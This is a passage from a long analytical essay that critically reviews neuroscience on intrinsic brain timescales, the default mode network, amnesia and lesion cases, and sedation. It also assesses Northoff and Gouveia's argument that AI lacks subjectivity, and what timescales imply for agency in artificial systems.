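These effect sizes describe differences between regions in an average brain, not differences between people, because the team averaged over the participants first. A long ACW also isn't specific to the DMN, since the core includes the frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular networks, which are most active during tasks in the outside world.

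The order of the regions hardly changed when people stopped resting and did something. The resting pattern accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation between regions during each task. Golesorkhi and colleagues infer that the brain has a stable temporal architecture that shapes how it handles tasks. That is a reasonable inference, but the same stability limits what the ACW can reveal about information. A measure that ranks regions in nearly the same order whether someone is following a story or moving a foot can't depend much on what, if anything, those regions are combining at the time. (The team did find changes specific to each task once it subtracted the resting values.)

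Other methods produce a similar order. *The brain and its time* reviews recordings from single neurons in monkeys, which show shorter timescales in sensory areas than in prefrontal areas. It also covers fMRI studies of people, in which the DMN is again among the slower networks.

The measured durations depend on the instrument and the filter. Golesorkhi's team worked with fluctuations between 1.3 and 50 hertz. A wave at 1.3 hertz takes about 770 milliseconds per cycle. Its correlation with itself falls to one half after a sixth of a cycle, or about 130 milliseconds, and to zero after a quarter of a cycle, or about 190. An ACW from these recordings can hardly be much longer than that, because the filter removed any slower drift. The fMRI studies look at fluctuations that take between 10 and 100 seconds per cycle, so by the same arithmetic their windows should be roughly 2 to 17 seconds. The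 DMN therefore has a position in a ranking but no single intrinsic timescale.

In *The arrow of time of brain signals in cognition* (2023), a different group, Deco, Sanz Perl and colleagues, trained a neural network to distinguish fMRI recordings played forwards from the same recordings played backwards. They trained it on recordings from 890 people and took their results from another 100. The easier the direction is to tell, the more lopsided the influences between brain regions should be. Across seven tasks, the regions that were most stable by this measure belonged mostly to the DMN, which Deco and colleagues take as some support for placing it at the top of the brain's hierarchy. The study did not measure how long regions hold information, and a region could occupy that position without holding information for long.

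### Slow signals that combine nothing

Two brain regions can have the same autocorrelation curve even if only one of them retains its past values. Suppose region A keeps 90 percent of its last value and adds a new input, which is fast and random. Region B keeps nothing and copies an input that drifts slowly because its source keeps 90 percent of its last value. With one sample every 2 seconds, both recordings have an ACW-50 of 13 seconds.

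If a brief extra pulse is added to the input of each region, 59 percent of it remains in region A 10 seconds later, mixed with everything that arrived in between, while in region B it is gone by the next sample. Only region A combines inputs from different times, and one can't tell this by watching the two regions at rest.

For a region like A, the ACW measures how long inputs persist, which is presumably why many researchers treat slow activity as a sign of integration. It is unclear how closely the regions of the DMN resemble A. When Chaudhuri and colleagues removed the long-range connections from a computer model of the monkey cortex, the ordering of regions from fast to slow disappeared. If real brains are similar, a region's slowness depends partly on the regions it is connected to, and a long ACW doesn't show that the region itself is holding the information.

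A short ACW can be misleading too, since a calendar program can issue a five-year-old reminder without any slow activity.

At least one study has tried to connect neural timescales with content. *From rest to task* (Northoff, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kumar and colleagues, who calculated how slowly the meaning of speech and the brain activity of listeners changed from moment to moment. Changes in the timescale of the speech helped to predict changes in the timescale of the brain signal, particularly in language regions. Northoff and colleagues call this relationship causal based on transfer entropy, a statistic that measures whether the past of one series improves predictions of another. This is weaker evidence of causation than an intervention would provide. A region like B, which copied slowly changing speech and kept none of it, could produce the same result.

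Golesorkhi and colleagues suggest that long windows allow the brain to sum and pool stimuli, but say nobody yet knows whether the length of a network's ACW is related to how much the network integrates.

### Stories in the wrong order

Uri Hasson, Christopher Honey and their colleagues played a recorded story to people in an fMRI scanner, either whole or with its paragraphs, sentences or single words shuffled. A shuffled sentence sounds the same as it did in the original story and differs only in what the listener heard before it.

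The researchers then compared the activity of the same region in different listeners. If a region responds only to the sound of the present word, its activity should rise and fall together in all listeners, even when the words are in random order. If it needs a paragraph of context, its activity should match across listeners when the paragraphs are intact but not when the sentences are out of order. The shortest intact pieces that still produce matching activity indicate how much past input the region uses.

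According to the summary in *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents*, the early sensory areas needed only single words, which lasted about 1 second. Parts of the temporal and parietal lobes corresponded to sentences of about 8 seconds, and the default mode network (DMN) to paragraphs of about 38 seconds.

This is much better evidence of integration than a long ACW, because the experimenters changed what came earlier and saw a different response to what came later. The DMN behaves like imaginary region A, which fits Yeshurun and colleagues' "sense-making" account.

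The 38-second figure, however, is the average length of the story's paragraphs, which varied by about 17 seconds either way. It is not a measured limit of the brain. If the actor had read at half the speed, the same paragraphs would have averaged more than a minute. If the DMN needs the whole paragraph, its window in seconds would also have doubled. Seconds may therefore be the wrong unit for describing a process that follows the units of a story.

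Boredom may also contribute. People who hear a jumble of words have little to attend to, so their minds will wander in different directions. Since the DMN is associated with mind wandering, its activity could diverge between listeners partly because of this, and not only because the scrambled words lack context. This is less of a worry for shuffled paragraphs, which people can still mostly follow.

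The DMN is slow at rest and also has a long window for stories. Golesorkhi and colleagues connect these two measurements in their review, where they argue that intrinsic timescales are key to processing input. The match suggests a link, but many properties of the cortex, including distance from the eyes and ears, change along the same path from the sensory areas to the DMN, so any two of them will be correlated. To show that the two are linked, an experiment would have to change the drift and find that the window for stories changed with it.

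### Long timescales and the self

The research most relevant to agency is about the self. Swanepoel lists awareness of oneself in time as one of the criteria for an agent, so if slow activity in the midline of the brain supports that awareness, it would be relevant to at least one philosophical account of agency.

Huang and colleagues (2016) recorded people at rest using fMRI, and Wolff and colleagues (2019) did so using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Both teams also gave participants a questionnaire about self-consciousness. According to *Project for a Spatiotemporal Neuroscience*, people with a higher PLE scored higher on private self-consciousness, which is roughly the habit of attending to one's own thoughts and feelings. Scores were related to the balance between slow and fast activity, but not to the strength of either alone. Wolff's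 team found a similar relationship with the ACW. However, the questionnaire seems a poor measure of agency, or even of a sense of lasting through time, because someone can keep every promise they make and rarely examine their feelings.

Kolvoort and colleagues measured behaviour instead. Their 31 participants, with an average age of 20, first rested for seven minutes during an EEG recording. They then learned to pair three shapes with the labels "you", "friend" and "stranger". On each trial, a shape and a label appeared for a tenth of a second each, either together or with a gap of 40, 120 or 700 milliseconds between them, and participants judged whether the pair was correct.

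People usually do better on pairs that refer to themselves, and these participants did too. When a matching shape and label appeared together, participants were about 12 percentage points more accurate and about 72 milliseconds faster for "you" than for the other labels. The researchers expected this advantage to last across the delays, and to last better in people with slower brain activity.

On average, the delay did not significantly change the advantage in accuracy. The advantage grew with longer delays in 14 people and shrank in 17. The team fitted a line to each person's results and correlated the slope of that line with the resting EEG. The correlation was 0.39 for the PLE, 0.34 for the PLE with the rhythms removed, and 0.27 for the ACW. People with slower resting activity therefore tended to have a self-advantage that stayed steady or grew as the delay lengthened.

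With only 31 people, these correlations are very imprecise. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.27 runs from about −0.1 to 0.57. The team reports the result as barely significant (p = 0.049) in a test for clusters of neighbouring electrodes, but the ACW correlation was no longer significant after controlling for working memory (p = 0.077). The PLE result was more robust to this adjustment.

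The team also estimated the activity of particular brain regions. In two midline regions, one at the front and one at the back, the correlations were between 0.43 and 0.48, and controlling for working memory changed them little. But the strongest correlation, 0.55, was for the PLE in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and was meant to be a comparison region. EEG locates activity poorly, and Kolvoort and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions about which regions matter.

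A deeper problem with the task is that it became easier as the gap between shape and label grew. Accuracy rose and responses became faster, probably because people had more time to take in the shape before the label arrived. If the gap had strained their ability to join the two, they should have done worse as it lengthened. It is therefore hard to see performance after a 700-millisecond gap as a measure of how well somebody integrates information over time.

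The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measured timescales either. Kolvoort and colleagues tentatively suggest "temporal pooling", in which a region sums the inputs that arrive within its window. But the average ACW in the study was about 36 milliseconds, and the longest delay was nearly 20 times that. If a signal lost half its correlation every 36 milliseconds, about one part in 700,000 would remain after 700 milliseconds. Real brain signals fade less regularly and have slower components, so something slow may well connect the shape with the label, but the measured window is far too short to do so.

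Northoff and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues (2022) and Wolman and colleagues (2023) as linking longer timescales at rest to a stronger tendency to connect outside stimuli with oneself. They cite Wolman's study as also linking this tendency to how much the ACW lengthens between rest and task. From these and other results, they build a theory in which the brain fits a brief stimulus into the longer window of an ongoing representation of the self. They suggest that temporal integration may be a sufficient neural condition for associating a stimulus with the self. But their review lists it as an important open question whether long timescales in the DMN provide a basis for the representation of the self.

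A longer window isn't always a sign of a stronger self. Golesorkhi and colleagues review an EEG study of people with schizophrenia, most of them recently recovered from a first episode, who had abnormally long ACWs during a task about the self. Healthy participants' ACWs shortened considerably when the task began, while the patients' barely did. The patients' ACWs were also statistically linked to disturbances of the self and other symptoms. However, an fMRI study in the same review found shorter timescales than normal across the brain in psychosis. Zilio and colleagues found unusually long ACWs in unresponsive patients and in people who were asleep or under anaesthesia. If slow activity helps at all, it must be possible to have too much of it, or the wrong kind.

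Georg Northoff is an author of all five studies of the self (Huang's, Wolff's, Kolvoort's, Smith's and Wolman's), as well as the 2026 review and both papers led by Golesorkhi. Studies that share an author tend to share measures, software and ways of framing the question, so these five together are weaker evidence than five from separate laboratories would be, though this is no reason to distrust any particular result. The story experiments and the monkey recordings come from other groups, but they support only the gradient, not the link with the self.

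### From seconds to plans

All of these studies correlate one measurement with another or follow a region's response over less than a minute. No participant pursues a goal for longer than it takes to press a key. Some experiments with monkeys are slightly more relevant to action because they link longer timescales at rest to better performance on tasks with a delay, but these delays are also short.

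A plan lasts much longer than the activity in these recordings. In the worked example, a region that keeps 90 percent of its activity from one sample to the next has an ACW-50 of 13 seconds, which would put it among the slower regions in fMRI. After an hour, or 1,800 samples, the correlation is 0.9^1800, or about 10^−82, which is effectively zero. The student who decided in January to go abroad in the autumn therefore can't be holding her decision in this kind of lingering activity. Her brain must have stored it in a more durable form, such as changed connections between neurons, and retrieve it when somebody offers her a flat.

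Slow activity could still help her retrieve the plan. To recognise that the flat conflicts with it, she has to follow the conversation long enough to understand what she is being offered, and the story experiments suggest that the DMN helps people do this. This would be one way to repair the argument about agency. An experimenter could test it by giving people an errand for later in the day, disrupting their DMN when the errand is due, and seeing whether they forget the errand but still follow the conversation, or fail at both.

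## Evidence from amnesia, brain injury and altered states

Brain injury can show what agency requires in a way that recordings can't. If someone has completely lost a capacity and is still an agent, agency doesn't require that capacity, and one well-documented case is enough to show this. But complete loss is hard to establish. Accidents and infections destroy whatever tissue they reach, the rest of the brain may take over some of the lost functions, and patients keep much of what they learned before the damage.

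### A man who could not picture tomorrow

The best-known case is K.C., who had a motorcycle accident in 1981. He lost much of the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex on both sides, as well as tissue elsewhere in the brain. Afterwards he couldn't recall a single episode from his life or imagine one in his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing tomorrow, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank", but he still remembered the question when Tulving checked. So although K.C. had lost mental time travel, an integration window of about 15 seconds seems to have survived.

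*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) collects evidence that people like K.C. are not trapped in the present, although several researchers and writers have described them that way. K.C. said that the future consists of events that haven't happened yet, that he could change it "by doing different things", and that a murderer can't undo the murder later. He put 10 of 15 events from his own life in the right order. Four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about: three accidents that had knocked him out and the time he permed his hair. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for the pleasures of the moment. If Swanepoel's criterion of awareness of oneself in time requires only this sort of knowledge, K.C. seems to meet it.

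His choices agreed with what he said. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, measured how quickly money lost value for him as the payment date moved further away. In tasks of this kind, a person chooses between, say, $60 now and $100 in a year, and the experimenter looks for the immediate sum that seems just as good as the delayed one. One common formula for the result is

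V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D, and k is the person's impatience. If k is 0.1 per year, $100 in ten years is worth $50 today. If k is 1, it is worth about $9.

K.C. would wait for a reward if it was big enough, and his curves for $100 and $2,000, over delays of up to ten years, lay well within the range of 18 control participants. According to Craver and colleagues, three other people with episodic amnesia, D.G., D.A. and H.C., also chose much as controls did. Someone stuck in the present might instead always take whatever is available now, or ignore the delay and always take the larger sum. K.C.'s results rule out both patterns in his case. But healthy people differ a good deal in patience, so the accident could still have made him somewhat more impatient than he would otherwise have been.

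The evidence about regret is harder to interpret. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain payment of 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who weighted each payment's value by its probability would choose the same payment both times. One explanation for this pattern, a version of the Allais paradox, is that people foresee how much they would regret giving up a sure thing and getting nothing. If foreseeing regret meant picturing it, K.C. should not have shown this pattern.

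Craver, Cova and colleagues tested this prediction in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel* and found that K.C. was as susceptible to the effect as controls. People may be able to take future regret into account without picturing it. Alternatively, regret may not be what causes the switch, in which case the result is not evidence of how K.C. related to his future. He could explain what regret is, and said that regretful people feel "mad at themselves", but he couldn't name any regret of his own or of his mother's.

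Mental time travel may still help make people patient. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*, a study of older adults, describes an earlier experiment in which healthy people became more willing to wait for a future reward when they imagined spending it, while people with hippocampal amnesia did not. However, in a dissertation by Kwan (2015), most of the people with amnesia did respond to cues about their future. Different cues may work in different ways, some of which may require only general knowledge of what the money could buy.

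Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, studied 12 patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the DMN's frontal region. Damage there makes people discount future rewards steeply and imagine their own future in little detail. K.C. couldn't picture the future at all but was no more impatient than other people, so the frontal region probably affects how people value the future in some way other than by helping them picture it. The patients with frontal damage are the best clinical evidence that part of the DMN helps people take the future into account when they choose, though their impatience doesn't stop them from being agents.

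Each question stated all the options, so none of these choices required anyone to carry information from one occasion to the next. The Iowa Gambling Task does require this. People draw cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money overall, and have to learn over many draws which decks to avoid. Earlier studies had found that people with amnesia from hippocampal damage never developed a clear preference for the better decks. Impulsiveness could explain such a failure, but Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues found no sign of it in the person with episodic amnesia they studied (*No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*). It seems more likely that people with amnesia fail because they can't build up a record of the wins and losses from each deck.

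The same weakness would presumably affect plans. K.C. had trouble learning new facts as well as remembering new episodes, so if he had decided on Monday to phone a friend on Friday, he would almost certainly have needed a reminder. Although he could weigh a reward ten years away, he probably couldn't have carried out a week-long project unaided. The experiments therefore show that agency survives the loss of mental time travel, but not that planning agency in Bratman's sense does.

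### What the patients kept

Someone who thinks agency requires temporal integration can reply that K.C. still integrated plenty of information over time. He kept his language, his skills and the facts he had learned in the thirty years before the accident. Relatives and written notes can also supply information that a person cannot retain, though whether such aids are part of the agent is a separate question. His case therefore does not test whether agency is possible without any information from the past.

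This reply is correct, but another reason for caution is that psychologists disagree about what people with episodic amnesia have lost. Craver and colleagues point to growing evidence that the deficit is in imagining scenes, and that it is largely independent of the ability to place events in the past or future. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* considers two explanations for why such patients tell poor stories. They may be unable to produce the details, or unable to bind the details together in space and time. The study found that patients can still construct a narrative. If the trouble lies mainly in producing details, K.C.'s ability to combine information over time was less damaged than his inability to remember yesterday would suggest.

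But the reply makes the criterion much weaker. If facts and habits learned long ago count as temporal integration over extended periods, then so does almost anything an animal has learned, and a dog that avoids the vet's street would meet the criterion. It could still exclude a thermostat, but it would no longer pick out full agents. The criterion would stay demanding only if it required new experience to keep shaping what the system does, and K.C. would meet that requirement only poorly.

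People whose episodic memory has been poor since childhood would provide a stricter test, because they never had a normal store of episodes from which to build their general knowledge. But even they can usually recall some past experiences.

### Injury along the midline

Hippocampal damage leaves most of the DMN's cortex in place. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a man, R, whose injuries extended much further. In 1980, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed his hippocampus and the surrounding area on both sides. It also destroyed the right medial prefrontal cortex and part of the left, about 90 percent of the insula (a fold of cortex linked to awareness of the body), and about 99 percent of the anterior cingulate cortex (on the midline near the front). When the team tested him at age 57, R had severe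 amnesia for new events but normal intelligence.

Two of the tests concerned the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing one's own actions. In the first, R and an experimenter each tickled six parts of his body, and he rated how ticklish it felt. Most people find their own touch less ticklish, and so did R, everywhere except his knees, which weren't ticklish at all. In each of the second test's 50 trials, he had 10 seconds to move a blue box onto a green one with a computer mouse. The computer secretly took away his control for part of the time, and he then rated how much control he had felt. His ratings fell as his real control fell, as healthy people's did.

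R's picture of himself was stable but out of date. He gave very similar answers to a personality questionnaire a year apart. He described himself as introverted, which is how his family remembered him before the illness, but his mother and sister now rated him as outgoing. About three decades of experience had hardly changed his view of his own character, which is a failure to integrate information over time. Despite this failure, he still told jokes, chose them to suit his audience, and said that he was the same person as the day before.

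R's case doesn't show that agency can survive without the DMN, because he still had much of it. The back of the network, including the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, was intact, and its activity was still correlated. Philippi and colleagues suggest that these regions may have supported his self-awareness. They also consider whether other parts of his brain took over in the years after his illness, but his caregivers reported that basic self-awareness already seemed intact within two weeks. They add that if other regions did take over, the damaged ones were not necessary for self-awareness.

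That is a good argument about brain tissue, but it doesn't refute a functional criterion. R would still meet the criterion if another region had taken over combining information. The tickling and the box task each took only seconds, so they couldn't show whether R's sense of agency depended on combining information over a longer period.

A different approach starts with people whose will to act is disrupted. In akinetic mutism, a person is awake but barely moves or speaks, apparently for lack of drive. In alien limb syndrome, a limb moves and the patient feels that someone else is moving it. In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018) collected published brain scans of 28 people with akinetic mutism or a milder form of it and 50 with alien limb, all after strokes. The injuries were in many different places. Only about a fifth of those that caused akinetic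 mutism were in the anterior cingulate cortex, and others were in the thalamus or brainstem.

The team used lesion network mapping to look for what the injuries had in common. For each patient, it traced the injury onto a standard brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the regions whose activity correlates with activity at that spot. It then overlaid the patients' maps. All 28 injuries that caused akinetic mutism were at sites connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, and 45 of the 50 that caused alien limb were at sites connected to the precuneus. To check that these patterns were specific to the will, the team compared the akinetic mutism injuries with 25 that paralysed one side of the body but left the wish to move, and the alien limb injuries with 39 that caused involuntary movements which people still experienced as their own.

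This gives the DMN only a small part in willed action. Akinetic mutism is the closest of these conditions to a loss of agency, and it was linked to the anterior cingulate cortex, which isn't a main part of the network. The precuneus is usually counted as part of the DMN, but Darby and colleagues don't interpret their result in terms of the network. A person with an alien hand is still an agent, and may well be trying to stop the hand. The team concedes that these patients might be right to disown movements they didn't intend, and that people who feel responsible for involuntary movements might be the ones who are mistaken.

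R had lost nearly all of his anterior cingulate cortex, yet he was talkative and friendly. Surgeons have also destroyed parts of this region to treat depression or chronic pain, and their patients lose less drive than people who have strokes there. Damage to the supposed centre of the network therefore doesn't always cause akinetic mutism, although recovery over many years may explain R's case.

The method itself is now also disputed. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) re-examined data from several studies because the maps for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy looked so alike. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports that their mathematical analysis suggested the map for any condition would eventually converge on nearly the same picture. Siddiqi, who has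 co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, told the magazine that he once had similar worries but became convinced that the results were real. The 2018 study is somewhat less vulnerable to this criticism because it used comparison injuries and found different peaks for its two conditions, although maps with different peaks can otherwise be very similar.

*Alien limb syndrome*, a review, describes patients with a degenerative disease whose symptoms were related to changes in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region towards the front of the brain that helps to prepare movements. It treats the network around the precuneus as one of several possible sources of the condition. The link between the precuneus and agency is therefore tentative. None of these lesion studies measured how long any region holds information.

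### Slower brain activity under sedation

If longer timescales made a system more of an agent, the timescales of brain activity should shorten as people lose the ability to act. For *Timescales of Intrinsic BOLD Signal Dynamics and Functional Connectivity*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave the anaesthetic propofol to 23 healthy volunteers and recorded their brain activity with fMRI. Fifteen of them had a 15-minute scan in each of four states: awake, lightly sedated, deeply sedated and recovered. Under deep sedation they no longer responded to spoken commands.

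Brain activity slowed under sedation. The correlation between the signal and its own value two seconds earlier rose from wakefulness to deep sedation, and returned to its starting level when the volunteers recovered. The signal's average frequency changed in the opposite direction, as expected. Both changes only narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.042 and 0.038). All ten networks that the team examined changed in much the same way, so the slowing wasn't specific to the DMN.

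People who can't respond may still be thinking or dreaming, so unresponsiveness doesn't prove that they have lost all agency. But they are plainly doing less to pursue their goals. A test that ranked systems by intrinsic timescale would rate these volunteers as better agents when they were too sedated to answer than when they were awake.

Huang and colleagues suggest that propofol synchronises the firing of neighbouring neurons, which slows the local signal, and that distant regions then communicate less. A defender of the criterion could argue that a slow signal isn't integration if the brain's regions have stopped communicating. That seems right, but then the timescale isn't enough, as with imaginary region B, and one would also have to measure communication between regions.

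Timescales don't always lengthen when people lose consciousness. The same team examined 12 surgical patients under a much higher dose of propofol and found that their fMRI timescales were shorter than when they were awake. Timescales were also shorter in 21 patients with disorders of consciousness, such as the vegetative state, than in 28 healthy people. Yet *Spectral peak analysis and intrinsic neural timescales*, an EEG study, found longer timescales in such patients. Both findings could be correct, because EEG mostly picks up much faster fluctuations than fMRI, and a brain could slow down in one range and speed up in the other. Studying sleep might help explain the difference, but *Auditory inputs modulate intrinsic neuronal timescales during sleep* notes that researchers have studied timescales in unconscious states relatively little.

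Northoff, Buccellato and Ventura (2025) review a wider range of states in *The Default Mode Network and inner time consciousness*. In their account, timescales are longer when consciousness is reduced, as in anaesthesia, and shorter when it is elevated, as in meditation and to some degree under psychedelics. The results from deep anaesthesia don't fit the claim about reduced consciousness, at least in fMRI. The claim about elevated consciousness is awkward for the criterion, because a meditator with shorter timescales can still get up when the bell rings and keep an appointment that afternoon.

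The review also describes a "flattening" of the brain's organisation around the DMN, so that the network stands out less from the rest. This happens in both reduced and elevated states, so it doesn't distinguish an anaesthetised patient from a meditator. In depression the brain's organisation is more centred on the DMN than usual, and in mania it is more centred on the networks for sensation and movement. People with depression often struggle to start anything, while people in a manic state may start far too much, so a more dominant DMN doesn't go with a greater readiness to act. Northoff and colleagues relate these patterns mainly to how people experience time, such as how fast it seems to pass and how much attention they give to the past, present or future. They offer these links as hypotheses, and a person who feels time passing slowly may still carry out their plans.

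## The argument from brain timescales to artificial systems

Some of the neuroscientists who study timescales in the brain have drawn conclusions about machines. In *Does artificial intelligence exhibit basic fundamental subjectivity?*, Northoff and Gouveia (2024) argue that AI has no subjectivity because it lacks the timescales of a human brain. Their argument is about subjectivity rather than agency, but a temporal criterion for agency would need an argument of the same form. It would have to identify a property of the brain, show that agency requires it, and establish whether machines have it. Other work based on the same neuroscience treats the brain's timescales as a design that engineers could copy.

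### Ten steps from human experience to AI

By basic subjectivity, Northoff and Gouveia mean something more elementary than thinking about oneself. When a woman tastes coffee, she tastes it from her own perspective, and the experience is hers. They call these two features "perspectiveness" and "mineness". The argument runs as follows:

1. Human beings have a basic subjectivity.
2. This subjectivity consists in perspectiveness and mineness.
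3. Perspectiveness and mineness depend on having a point of view.
4. The most basic layer of a point of view is a relation in time between self and world, which the brain creates through its timescales.
5. Studies of the self support the claim that timescales matter in this way.
6. AI does not have such timescales.
7. So AI cannot relate to the world in time through them.
8. So AI cannot have the basic layer of a point of view.
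9. Without that layer, AI lacks perspectiveness and mineness.
10. So AI shows no sign of basic subjectivity.

These timescales are "scale-free" and "nested". Activity is scale-free if the balance between slower and faster fluctuations is the same in every part of the range. With a power-law exponent (PLE) of 1, for example, power drops tenfold from 0.01 to 0.1 hertz and also from 1 to 10 hertz. Timescales are nested if the shorter ones fit inside the longer ones, as syllables fit inside words and words inside sentences. Northoff and Gouveia compare nested timescales to Russian dolls. They think the brain's timescales fit inside the world's in the same way, and that a brain that shares more timescales with the world has a point of view that extends further into it.

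### Does a point of view depend on timescales?

Northoff and Gouveia postulate a link between timescales and a point of view. They illustrate it with bats, which hear ultrasound that people can't, and attribute the difference to the timescales of the two brains. But a nerve cell can fire only about a thousand times a second, so no part of a bat's brain keeps time with a sound wave of 50,000 cycles a second. The bat's inner ear sorts sounds by pitch and sends signals along different nerve fibres at ordinary firing rates. Bats hear ultrasound because their ears can detect it, and the microphones that naturalists use to find bats pick up the same sounds. If a sensor is enough to share a timescale with the world, an AI system connected to one of these microphones shares it too.

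Northoff and Gouveia take their account of a point of view from Campos and Gutierrez, who separate two meanings of the phrase. In the first, a point of view is part of someone's mental life, like an opinion. In the second, it is an opportunity to see or think about something, and it can exist without belonging to anyone. A hilltop offers a view of the valley even when nobody is standing there. Northoff and Gouveia build their most basic layer on the second meaning. Since a point of view in that sense needn't be anyone's, it is hard to see how the layer could produce mineness.

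They also treat the PLE as a measure of how well slow and fast activity are integrated. But adding up many independent random signals, some slow and some fast, in the right proportions produces a scale-free signal even though none of them affects the others. Transistors produce roughly this kind of noise, called flicker noise, so even the chips that run AI models have a kind of scale-free activity. That shouldn't count in AI's favour, because engineers design digital circuits to work despite the noise. The argument therefore needs a further condition, perhaps that slow activity influences fast activity, and the PLE alone can't show whether a system meets it.

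### What the studies of the self support

Most of the supporting experiments compare material about oneself with other material. Northoff and Gouveia describe a study in which Smith and colleagues recorded participants' EEG during two eight-minute stories, one about the participant and one that was the same for everybody. The autocorrelation window (ACW) was longer during the story about the participant. Wolman and colleagues showed people faces that blended their own with another. The longer version of the window, ACW-0, was related to how strongly people leaned towards one answer, and the shorter version, ACW-50, to how accurate they were.

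These experiments don't measure mineness. They used people's own faces and stories, but by Northoff and Gouveia's definition, the basic form of self-awareness requires neither recognising oneself in a mirror nor having a story about oneself. This implies that when a man hears a stranger's life story, the experience is as much his own as when he hears about himself. Participants had mineness in both conditions, so the difference in the ACW can't be the difference between having it and lacking it.

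Longer windows during self-related material also would not show that a self requires long windows, because something can vary with self-related processing without being necessary for a self. If people's pulses quickened when they heard their own names, for example, it wouldn't follow that a creature without a pulse can't have a self.

Evidence from loss of consciousness is more relevant, and Northoff and Gouveia mention that the PLE is abnormal in such states. But anaesthetised brains still have slow and fast activity, and their timescales are longer than normal in some studies and shorter in others. Anaesthetics also change many other things in the brain. To show that subjectivity requires certain timescales, one would need to disrupt those timescales while changing as little else as possible.

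### The claim that AI lacks timescales

Northoff and Gouveia base their claim about AI on how the systems are built rather than on measurements of their activity. They wrote in 2024 that a neural network is fixed once training ends, and that adding new information requires retraining it. Their example is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go but couldn't play chess. The company built another program, AlphaZero, to do that. They add that AI systems process their inputs passively and have no bodies.

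AlphaGo's narrowness is weak evidence about how long it carries information forward. A program could play only one game and retain information for hours, or play a hundred games and retain nothing from one move to the next. AlphaZero is also an awkward example of narrowness, because its learning method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each.

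Fixed connections also do not rule out long timescales. Imaginary region A has a long window because it keeps 90 percent of its activity from one sample to the next. Its activity changes, but that percentage and its wiring stay the same. The connection strengths in a language model are normally fixed after training too, but text in its context window (the text it can take into account in a single pass) can change its answers. So the claim that new information requires retraining was already too strong for ChatGPT, which Northoff and Gouveia name in their abstract.

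Their own conclusion cites an exception to the claim about bodies, work connecting the language model GPT-4 to a humanoid robot called Alter3. They respond that a system can move and react without experiencing its movements. This is reasonable, but it means that giving a system a body wouldn't settle the matter, so the argument still has to depend on timescales.

### "Does not" and "cannot"

Northoff and Gouveia state their conclusion in two incompatible ways. In their abstract they write that AI lacks subjectivity "as per current state", and in their final section they allow that future AI might have the necessary timescales. But elsewhere they write that AI "is not and cannot be conscious".

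If subjectivity requires certain timescales and present AI lacks them, then present AI lacks subjectivity. To conclude that AI can never have subjectivity, one would also have to show that no machine could ever have those timescales. Northoff and Gouveia don't show this, and they even recommend trying to reproduce the brain's timescales in AI. Their argument could therefore support, at most, the claim about current systems. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also doubts that AI is conscious but does not claim that a conscious artefact is impossible.

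Northoff and Gouveia also acknowledge that the step from a missing point of view to missing perspectiveness and mineness is indirect, and that it fails if those features don't presuppose a point of view. They assume that a point of view necessarily involves experience, and accept that someone who rejects this assumption could reject the conclusion. The second concession is important because Campos and Gutierrez's empty hilltop seems to be a point of view without experience.

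### From subjectivity to agency

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not support a conclusion about agency without another premise, such as that only a system with basic subjectivity can be an agent. This premise has some plausibility, since one may think that a real agent acts for its own sake, and that this requires a subject for whom things can go well or badly. Swanepoel similarly requires that an agent be aware of itself in time.

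But if agency required subjectivity, it would be very hard to detect. We can see that a marine worm is after food without knowing whether it has any experience, yet we would have to settle that question before we could describe what the worm was doing. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoided making consciousness a condition for agency, and many of the reasons for calling something an agent, such as its ability to pursue a goal when circumstances change, don't involve consciousness either.

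The argument could leave out subjectivity and claim that agency itself requires sharing many timescales with the world. This claim is more promising, because acting well often depends on timing. A system that checks its surroundings once a day can't dodge a falling branch, and one that loses all its information every minute can't look after a crop. But the timescales a system needs depend on its goals. A robot vacuum cleaner has to deal with furniture in its way and dust that gathers over days, but it can ignore the movement of the earth's crust. The range of shared timescales would therefore help to show which goals a system can pursue, but not whether it is an agent. The evidence would also have to come from how well systems act, so experiments in which people recognise their own faces would help little.

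### Building the timescales into machines

In a 2021 review, Golesorkhi, Northoff and colleagues suggested giving an artificial agent a hierarchy of fast and slow parts, along with the brain's division into core and periphery. In their view, the world contains short events within longer ones, and an agent whose activity has a similar structure could adapt to it better. The agent's internal organisation would have to keep changing as its surroundings changed. Three years later, Northoff and Gouveia argued that AI lacks the brain's timescales.

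They mention an existing design as a first step, the multiple timescale recurrent neural network. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so its past can affect its response to new input. In simplified form, each unit in such a network follows the rule

new activity = (1 − 1/τ) × old activity + (1/τ) × input

where τ sets how slowly the unit changes. If τ is 10, the unit keeps 90 percent of its activity at each step, like imaginary region A. If τ is 100, it keeps 99 percent, and the effect of an input takes about ten times as long to fade. A designer can therefore create fast and slow units by choosing numbers.

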